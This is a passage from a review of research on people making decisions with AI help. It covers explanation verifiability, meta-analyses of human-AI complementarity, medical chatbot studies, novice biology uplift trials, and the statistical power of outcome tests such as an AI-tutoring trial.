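The team also tried explaining both options whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the answers it was unsure of, but their accuracy did not improve. In one version of this design, a person wrote the explanations. On the LSAT, 63% of people who got that version called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

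### Ratings and guessing games

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared real decisions with two of the easier tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim described. In one test, people say which explanation they prefer, and in the other they guess the AI's output.

People looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In a separate experiment, other people were told the true fat content and guessed the AI's answer from the same kinds of explanation.

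| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people guessing the AI's answer | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The results of the guessing game did not reveal that one kind of explanation was better at exposing the AI's mistakes, and people making real decisions preferred the less effective kind. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the guessing game forces people to study the explanations, whereas someone making a decision can skip a demanding explanation and accept the advice.

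The two kinds did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. So although the ratings did not predict who would catch mistakes, they did not lead people to a clearly worse tool for this AI.

Explanations raised accuracy here, from 68% with advice alone to 74%. Only 19 people had advice without explanations, and the statistical test treated each of their 24 answers as separate evidence, which makes the gain look more certain than it is. The team got the same main results when it repeated both experiments. Even so, people with explanations did no better than they would have by accepting all the advice.

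### Explanations that let a person check the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) proposed a reason for these disappointing results. They argue that explanations contribute to *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, only as far as they let the person verify the AI's answer. The next section covers a meta-analysis of how often complementary performance happens.

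Their main example is a maze. An AI claims there is a way through, and the person has to decide whether it is right. Without an explanation, she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are likewise hard to solve but easy to check.

An AI that is usually wrong can still help people if they can easily check its answers. Suppose an AI identifies the object in a picture from 1,000 possibilities and is right 10% of the time, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone will accept the correct answers and work out the rest herself, for a total accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

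Most explanations that researchers have tested describe how the AI reached its answer, which is less useful for checking whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighting may accurately show why the AI chose that label, but the label is wrong, and a person who reads only the highlighted words will probably accept it. If the AI instead gives a bad reason for a right answer, the person may reject the answer, and at best she has to start again.

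The same kind of highlighting works well for a question such as where Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm the answer. Whether people can use an explanation to check an answer depends on the question as well as the format. A path drawn through a maze proves that there is a way through, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none, and a path to one exit doesn't prove that it is the nearest of three. No explanation can prove in advance that a borrower will repay a loan.

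Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that explanations let people check the AI's answer, including mazes and trivia questions, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, which include the tasks from Bansal and colleagues, people and AI together did better than either alone with or without explanations.

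The pattern is striking, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking. Some of their decisions were debatable. For example, they classed the short LSAT arguments as impossible to check, although a careful reader can compare an argument with the question.

They also criticise the usual definition of over-reliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, it is sensible for her to accept the AI's advice, yet by that definition she over-relies whenever the advice she accepts is wrong. They prefer to ask whether she follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right, given what she knows. This is close to the standard Hullman and colleagues proposed for judging decisions.

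### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested such arguments on 320 people. Participants read a short profile and predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time, supplied a prediction. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

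Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but much of that increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase agreement further, but they slowed people down. Fok and Weld would have expected explanations to fail here, because a profile can't show whether someone passed, however persuasive the AI's explanation is.

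Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got a very different result with LSAT questions. Eighty university students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. One group saw expert-written explanations from the study by Bansal and colleagues.

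| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Its own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Seeing the AI's own explanations raised students' scores by 24 points over seeing the answer alone, with 16 points from accepting more of its right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. Greater agreement with the AI can't fully explain the last row, because copying every answer would have scored 60%.

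Explanations may have helped with LSAT questions because each question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. The experts' explanations were also arguments, but they may have been too short to check this way.

The gain is large, but each group had only 20 students and saw only four wrong answers, so one or two unusually obvious mistakes could account for much of it. The study also had no group that answered the LSAT questions without AI, so it can't establish complementary performance.

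The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people pick the shape that completes a pattern. In an experiment with 100 students, those working alone got 25% right and those who saw an AI's answer got between 54% and 61%. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities made no significant difference. In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and was 49% when they saw an explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. Written explanations may help less with these puzzles because people have to turn the sentences back into shapes to check them against the picture. The visual puzzle experiments also used older AI models, so the type of task may not be the only reason for the difference.

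### Arguments without a recommendation

If people accept an explained recommendation too readily, they could instead be given arguments without a recommendation. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tried this with 450 people in Germany who were reporting illegal posts on an imitation social network. European law requires large platforms to let users report illegal content, and users have to say why it is illegal. Each person saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and had to choose the section of German law that each illegal post broke.

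One group had no AI help, another saw a single suggested section with a short rationale, and the third saw arguments for and against several sections, with none selected. For both groups with AI, the researchers made the help right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right section when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
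| Right section when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 5-point loss when the AI was right could easily be chance, unlike the 28-point gain when it was wrong. If both figures are accurate, the arguments improve results overall unless the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because a real AI's error rate might change how closely people read.

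The arguments helped most when the AI made a plausible mistake, such as confusing incitement to crime with incitement to hatred. They did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the arguments, because the group that saw them also had no highlighted answer to copy. Showing the list of sections with no AI help might have protected people from the AI's mistakes just as well. Sekwenz and colleagues compare accuracy only between the two groups with AI, so their results don't show whether it would have.

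### Rejecting good advice

People sometimes trust AI too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of car accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, on a scale from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth." Participants marked their own judgment on the same scale. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

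When the detector called an account a lie, people moved an average of 19 points out of 100 towards "truth," but when it called an account true, they moved only 5 points towards "lie." This made them less accurate. Given a random true account and a random false one, the better detector scored the true one as more truthful 90% of the time, while people who had seen its verdicts did so only 76% of the time.

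Loconte and colleagues also report that people moved further from the detector's accusations when the accusations were more confident. Part of this is arithmetic, because someone who ignored the detector and marked every account at 60 out of 100 would be 15 points from a hesitant accusation at 45 and 55 points from a confident one at 5. The result therefore doesn't prove that confidence itself made people less willing to accept the accusations.

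Participants may also have been acting reasonably. Half of the accounts were lies, but the main instructions mentioned only that the set contained both truths and lies. Suppose a participant assumed that 10% were lies, as one might in ordinary life. On that assumption, an accusation from a detector that is right 89% of the time would be correct only 47% of the time, so she would have good reason to doubt it. Loconte and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as the social risk of calling someone a liar and people's overconfidence in their ability to spot lies.

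The detector gave verdicts and confidence scores but no explanations, so the study can't show whether a good explanation would have persuaded people. It does show that people may rely too little, as well as too much, on advice they can't check. They had little way to check a stranger's story about an operation, and they went with their own sense of whether it was true.

### Whether the verification thesis survives

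Fok and Weld's thesis, that explanations help when they let people check the AI's answer, is still a useful guide to which explanations are worth trying. Explanations helped people a great deal with LSAT questions, where they could check the answer, but did not improve their predictions about students and incomes, where they could not. However, the thesis did not predict the LSAT result, because Fok and Weld had classed explanations for the same kind of question as impossible to check. If researchers decide whether an explanation allows checking only after seeing whether it helped, no result can count against the thesis.

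A fair test would measure how well people can check AI answers before measuring how well they decide. Researchers could show one group right and wrong answers with explanations, and time how long people take to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. They could then see whether the explanations that helped people do this quickly also improve other people's decisions on new questions.

The study of illegal posts also suggests that people can catch more mistakes without proof of the right answer if the AI doesn't recommend a single answer. Fok and Weld mention this approach as an alternative to the recommendations they analyse, so the finding narrows their thesis but doesn't contradict it. Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, covered later under human oversight, are also relevant to whether people need an AI's verdict or just the evidence.

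## Comparing people using AI with people alone and AI alone

Suppose a person scores 70 on a test alone, an AI scores 90 alone, and the person scores 80 with the AI's help. The help raised the person's score by 10 points, but the person's involvement left the result 10 points below the AI's own score. The person can use the first difference, called the uplift, to decide whether to use the AI. An employer can use the second to judge whether the AI would do the work better without her.

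Complementary performance is a harder standard than uplift. The person and the AI together must do better than whichever of them does better alone, so here they would have to score above 90. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write this in terms of errors:

L(together) < min( L(person), L(AI) )

where L is the error over a set of cases with known answers. An experiment can test this only if researchers also run the AI alone. The two trials of programmers described earlier, for example, compared people's work with and without AI, which gives the uplift.

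A score of 80 is less impressive than it looks, because the person could get it, on average, by tossing a coin whenever she and the AI disagreed. Say the test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Both are right on 63 questions, only the AI on 27, only the person on 7, and neither on 3. If she could always tell whose answer was right, she would score 97. To beat the AI's score of 90, she has to overrule it correctly more often than wrongly. If she wrongly overrules it on 3 of the 27 questions, she has to correctly overrule it on at least 4 of the 7.

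### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 effect sizes. The paper compared results on different scales using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

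| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

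An effect of 0.64 would move a typical person to about the 74th percentile of people working without AI. So AI usually helped, but on average the person and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone.

About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, and only 34 of the 370 came from creative work such as writing text or making images. People and AI together did better on creative work than on decisions, but the data don't show that they reliably beat both people alone and AI alone on creative work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

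The last two rows of the table show the largest difference. One research team used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers. People identifying birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI did alone.

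Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The person also had the final say in more than 95% of the systems, which may be a simpler part of the explanation. Someone who is better than the AI can keep her score by sticking to her own answers, so a few good changes are enough to improve it. Someone who is worse has to give up her own answer in most disagreements just to match the AI.

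The baseline is also slightly too high, because researchers pick the better performer, people alone or AI alone, after seeing the scores. Suppose both would average 70 in the long run, and each measured average is typically off by 3 points. The higher of the two measurements will be about 71.7 on average, so people using the AI will seem to fall short even if their true average is 71. But this bias nearly disappears when the AI is far ahead of people, so it can't explain the losses in those cases.

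The average also combines results that changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from just 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss from people using AI, compared with whichever of the two performed better alone. Few of the studies up to June 2023 could have tested chatbots like today's.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a later meta-analysis by the same three researchers. It covers only generative AI, and nearly all of its studies are new. AI agents update it by finding papers, deciding which ones qualify and extracting the numbers. On October 26, 2026, it held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the loss may not have grown.

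Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence than the first. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The collection also excludes papers that have not passed peer review, which delays evidence on the newest models. To check the agents' work, an AI from a different company reviewed 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the first-round decisions and 83% of the decisions after a full reading, and it found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

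In the 2024 analysis, experiments that included explanations did not show significantly better results, but in the 2026 analysis they showed a larger uplift. Experiments in the 2026 analysis also did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance. The experiments differ in many other ways, so these results suggest designs to try but don't prove that explanations or dividing the work caused the gains.

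### When people and AI beat both

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People first worked alone and then talked to either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. The researchers estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points, to above what GPT-4o scored alone. Working with Llama raised them by 16 percentage points, even though Llama alone did worse than the average person.

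People cannot have made all of these gains by copying, because they also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Practice might have helped, since everyone worked alone first. The main results held when the researchers added 3,056 answers from a second version of the experiment and estimated the effects of practice and fatigue separately.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's advice but could not reply to it. On average, people with advice did better than either people alone or the AI alone, but on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than unaided people. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible for someone who always knew whose answer was right. For the law school questions, Riedl and Weidmann also found that the advantage over the better performer might not carry over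 to new questions.

The contrast fits the idea that conversation lets people get more from an AI than its first answer. But the two datasets also differ in their models, questions and participants, which could also explain the contrast.

Some people are also better than others at working with AI, and this skill only partly overlaps with being good at the task. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38% of the variation in this skill cannot be predicted from how well people do alone. People who were better at working out what information the AI had did better when using it, but not when working alone. An experimenter who recruits people with the right subject knowledge could still misjudge the uplift if those people are unusually good or bad at using AI.

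Another success shows that studies need to define "alone". In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managing stock with a language model scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the two working separately. In every condition, though, a conventional ordering algorithm ran first. The experiment therefore shows that a person and a language model do better together than separately when both have the algorithm, but it didn't test how a person would do with no computer help.

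### How medical information gets lost

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford found a large gap between AI alone and people using AI in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, 1,298 people in the UK took part. They read scenarios written by doctors, said what the condition might be, and chose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing their family doctor. Each person was randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine.

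When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models managed at most 34.5% and 44.2%. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives two further figures that help to locate the loss:

| | Cases with a relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| By a model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
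| By a model while talking to a participant | 65–73% |
| By participants using a model, in their own answer | at most 34.5% |
| By participants without a model | 47% |

Roughly 22 to 30 points were lost before the model named a relevant condition, and at least 30 more were lost between the model's replies and the participant's answer. Better medical knowledge would do little to reduce either loss.

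The first loss came partly from what people typed. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. Small differences in wording also changed the advice when two people described the same bleeding in the brain to GPT-4o. One reported the sudden onset of the worst headache ever, and the model advised going to the emergency room. The other reported a terrible headache, and the model recommended rest in a dark room.

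The second loss happened after the model had named a relevant condition. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that replies often mixed good and bad information, and people struggled to tell them apart. Someone who sees the right condition listed with several wrong ones may still choose a wrong one.

The computer scientist Ute Schmid told heise online that the high scores of the models working alone are somewhat misleading, because experts had probably written the queries. This matters for the choice of baseline, because a hospital could let an AI read scans without a doctor, but no AI can diagnose a patient at home unless somebody describes the symptoms. The 94.9% is therefore closer to an upper limit on what the conversation could achieve than to the score of a system that could replace the patient.

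*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of medical AI usually begin after someone has turned vague complaints into a clear case. Doctors do this by questioning the patient. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and this questioning matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

Participants were imagining an illness, whereas someone with real stomach pain could have said where it hurt if asked. The study took place in late 2024, and chatbots have changed since. OpenAI told reporters that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. That should reduce the first loss, but people could still choose the wrong condition from a list.

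Doctors can describe a case properly, but they too have scored lower when using an AI than the AI did alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial of 50 physicians, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the scores as 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

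Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, changed how doctors used the AI. Seventy clinicians worked on cases in the same format, but they pasted each complete case into a customised GPT-4. Some saw its opinion first. Others wrote their own answers first, and the AI compared the two opinions and pointed out where they differed. Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The AI alone scored 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%), which was not significantly different from either group's score with AI.

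The new procedure clearly improved doctors' scores and brought them close to the AI's, but they did not beat it. The AI-alone score came from only 30 answers, so a small difference in either direction would be hard to detect. The researchers also noticed that when the AI gave its analysis second, the supposedly independent analysis seemed to draw on the doctor's answers, which would make it less of a second opinion than the doctor thought.

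Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies of clinicians using language models. Only two had accuracy results that could be combined, and the resulting interval, from a 92% fall to a 33-fold rise, was too wide to be informative. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI.

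### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The tasks came from eight sets of problems, all done on a computer, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition they could use several language models and the internet, and in the other only the internet. Ten people alternated between the conditions, and the other 47 worked in just one.

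Access to the models raised accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers' figure for people with the models, 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, not of percentages.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Uplift over the internet is still the main result for assessing the risk of misuse, because it estimates what AI adds to what a novice could already do. Judging by the models' own scores, though, this estimate may be too low for people who use AI more skilfully. The tasks also involved no physical work, which a separate 2026 trial, covered in the next section, tested with novices in a laboratory.

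### What the test measures once AI is better than most people

When an AI is far better than the people using it, their joint score depends mostly on how readily they accept its answers. Suppose an AI gets 98% of yes-or-no questions right. One person copies every answer and scores 98%. Another checks each answer, catches half of the AI's mistakes, wrongly overrules 2% of its right answers, and scores about 97%. A developer who used this score to choose what help the AI gives would favor whatever encourages copying, even though only the second person catches any mistakes.

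There is also a theoretical argument that such tests will eventually favor removing the person. Amin and colleagues model people who treat an AI's opinion as fresh evidence even when it rests on facts they have already considered. For example, a doctor who sees a shadow on a scan, and then hears from an AI that saw the same shadow, may count it twice. The researchers prove that if people make this mistake, an AI above a certain level of ability does better alone than both the unaided person and the person it is helping. If the two rely on largely the same facts, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than the person, so complementary performance never happens. Training or a better display could reduce the double counting and raise that level.

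Ferrario and colleagues object to using complementary performance as the goal even when people can achieve it. A person who scores 30 and an AI that scores 35 meet the standard if they score 40 together, which may still be far too low for the job. The standard also ignores how large the gain is and what it takes to achieve, so an improvement of a tenth of a point counts even if the work takes twice as long. Researchers can calculate it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about her current patient. Ferrario and colleagues would treat past success as one sign, among others, that a way of working is reliable.

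These objections are good reasons not to rely on a single score, but they don't justify testing only the AI. In many uses, a person decides what to ask, supplies the facts and acts on the answer. The Oxford study shows that a test without people can predict the result badly. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that their 2024 analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help.

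Average accuracy can also hide what people contribute. Suppose that in 1,000 cases an AI alone makes 2 dangerous mistakes and 40 minor ones, while a doctor using it makes 1 dangerous mistake and 80 minor ones. The AI alone is more accurate, but if a dangerous mistake does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, its mistakes add up to 240 units of harm and the doctor's to 180. A hospital would then have good reason to keep the doctor involved.

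The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital that could automate a task needs the scores for people alone, AI alone, and people using AI, and it needs to know how serious different mistakes would be. A developer of a chatbot for patients mainly needs to know how much it improves on what patients would otherwise do, and can use the AI-alone score to see how much information is lost in the conversation.

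A developer choosing between two explanations from the same AI doesn't need to know how people alone or the AI alone would score. If people score 80 with one explanation and 84 with the other, the second is 4 points better whether people alone would have scored 70 or 90.

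## What outcome tests cost and how noisy they are

If 80% of people decide correctly with one explanation and 84% with another, the gap could be luck. When each person makes one decision, an experimenter needs about 1,400 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose 60% of people would solve a problem with one AI's help and 65% with another's. *Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will give a statistically significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people per group is

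n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets, 0.4675 here, measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. The difference is 0.05, so each group needs about 1,470 people. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

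Giving each person ten tasks reduces the number of people needed, but by less than a factor of ten, because someone who solves one task is more likely to solve the others. If a person's results on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.1, ten tasks done by one person carry as much information as about 5.3 tasks done by different people (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.1)). Each group then needs about 280 people. Even with unlimited tasks per person, it would need about 150, because a small group may happen to contain unusually strong or weak solvers.

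A preference test can use a much smaller sample. With the same power, an experimenter needs about 780 comparisons to detect that people prefer one AI's answers 55% of the time. But a 55% win rate and a 5-point rise in success are not effects of equal size, because a win rate measures how often people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. An AI whose answers are always slightly more pleasant could win 90% of comparisons without helping anyone solve more problems.

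A rater who could foresee perfectly whether each answer would lead someone to the solution would still have to guess when both would or neither would. If the two AIs have success rates of 65% and 60%, only the better AI's answer would work in 26% of comparisons and only the other's in 21%. She would guess in the remaining 53%, so she would pick the better AI 52.5% of the time. Detecting that edge over chance would take about 3,100 comparisons. The advantage of ratings is that each one takes little work, not that they measure usefulness more precisely.

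Many trials of AI help are far too small to detect a 5-point rise. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 such trials, which had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people per group and one task each, a trial has 80% power only if the help raises success from 60% to about 83%. If the true rise is 5 points, such a trial will give a significant result less than one time in ten, and only if it happens to measure a difference of 18 points or more. A reader who sees only the significant results will therefore think the help raises success several times more than it does.

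*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims, because early studies set precedents for a young field. That raises the number of people needed per group from 1,470 to about 2,500. Testing whether the help adds 5 points more for novices than for experts takes about four times the original 1,470 per group, because the experimenter must compare two differences, each measured on only half the people.

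### StudentBench

In September 2026, Northcutt and colleagues published an unusually large outcome test of AI tutors. They analysed results from 2,383 students preparing for questions like those in the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Each student took a 27-question test in maths or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to spend an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Everyone then took a second test of the same length without help. 86 of the students did both subjects.

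| How students spent the hour | Average gain (points out of 100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated videos | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |
| Lowest-scoring AI tutor | 12.1 | 9.7 to 14.5 |
| Highest-scoring AI tutor | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
| Human tutor | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |

Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 points more than students who watched videos (interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and two more questions answered correctly. No group practised GRE questions without a tutor, so the trial can't show how much of this gain came from the tutor rather than the practice.

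Students' learning gains did not differ significantly among the 12 AI tutors tested in both subjects (p = .755). But when 51 experts with long GRE experience compared pairs of lesson plans written for the same student, their choices clearly separated most of the tutors. The experts tended to favor plans from Anthropic's Opus models. Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, also had the highest learning gain, but the newer Opus 5 had the third lowest.

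Perhaps the tutors really do teach about equally well. A student with a mediocre lesson plan may still get good explanations and plenty of practice in an hour's tutoring. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies make up for weaker plans. In maths, students who got faster replies sent more messages, students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right learned more. These are correlations the team found while exploring the data, so they can't show that faster replies caused the learning.

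Or the test may have been too weak to distinguish the tutors. Each tutor taught only about 160 students, and a student's gain typically differed by about 15 points from the gain predicted from their starting score. The trial therefore had 80% power to distinguish two tutors only if one was better by nearly 5 points, which is most of the benefit of having a tutor at all. Detecting a 2-point difference would require about 900 students per tutor, or nearly 11,000 in total.

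The p-value also makes the tutors look more alike than the data do, because it includes a correction for running three such tests. The published gains and intervals imply an uncorrected value of about .25, so chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in four. The data are consistent with all the tutors being equally good, but also with a true gap of about 6 points between the best and the worst.

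So the trial doesn't settle whether the experts' ratings predict learning. The experts' agreement shows that the plans differed in ways experts notice, but those differences may not matter to students.

### Showing that two kinds of help are equal

A tiny trial will almost always fail to find a difference, even if there is one, so failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. An *equivalence test* starts by assuming there is a difference large enough to matter. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within it.

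Northcutt and colleagues used this method to compare AI tutors as a group with human tutors. They set a margin of a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4.09 points either way. Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with a 90% interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 more. That interval lies within the margin, so the result passed (p = .015). But the margin was generous, at about two thirds of the benefit of AI tutoring over no tutoring. The interval is more informative than the pass, because it suggests that students with AI tutors gained at most about 2 points less.

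However, that interval rests on few independent observations. Nine human tutors per subject taught only 140 sessions. If one tutor is unusually good, all her students do well for the same reason, so their results are not fully independent. Sessions linked by a shared tutor, or by a student who did both subjects, formed seven clusters, and one cluster held 102 of the 140 sessions. This left 1.59 effective degrees of freedom, which is about as much information on the size of random variation as two or three independent measurements would give.

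Accounting for clusters usually widens an interval, but here treating all the students as independent would give a wider one, from roughly 2.7 points less to 1.6 more, so the published interval may be narrow by chance. Both intervals still lie inside the margin, and the result also held when the team left out students who had done both subjects. It is less secure for each subject alone, because the verbal result did not pass and the maths result failed in a simpler analysis that ignored starting scores.

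The cost difference is much clearer. An hour with Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model from Google, cost 6.7 cents in computing, compared with a reference price of $75 for a human tutor. Northcutt and colleagues divide each cost by the average gain, which gives half a cent per point for Gemma and $4.81 for human tutors, a ratio of 918. But both gains include the improvement that students made without a tutor. Subtracting that gives about 1.3 cents and $10.60 per point, a ratio of roughly 840. More expensive AI was not clearly better. Students using GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost $21.24 a session, gained 15.7 points and those using Gemma gained 13.1, but that difference could easily be chance.

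Gemma also passed the equivalence test against human tutors, but only narrowly (p = .044), and it was one of 12 tutors tested without a correction for multiple tests. Its students may have gained anywhere from almost 4 points less to almost 2 points more than students with human tutors.

Measuring all this cost far more than the AI tutoring. Students earned $50 per session, or about $123,000 for the analysed sessions alone. The company Handshake AI ran and funded the study, and recruited students through its own platform. It has released the data and code, so others can check the analysis.

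### When almost nobody finishes

Even a well-planned trial can fail if the task is too hard. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work. Half could use language models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether a person completed a sequence of three tasks.

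Before the trial, the team assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. But only 5 of 76 people finished without AI (6.6%) and 4 of 77 with it (5.2%). The interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

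A low success rate makes even large relative improvements hard to detect. If 6.6% of people succeed without help, an experimenter needs about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Partial progress was more informative. The researchers divided four of the five tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Under a statistical model of how far people got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The researchers also used a model that pooled final success across all five tasks, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

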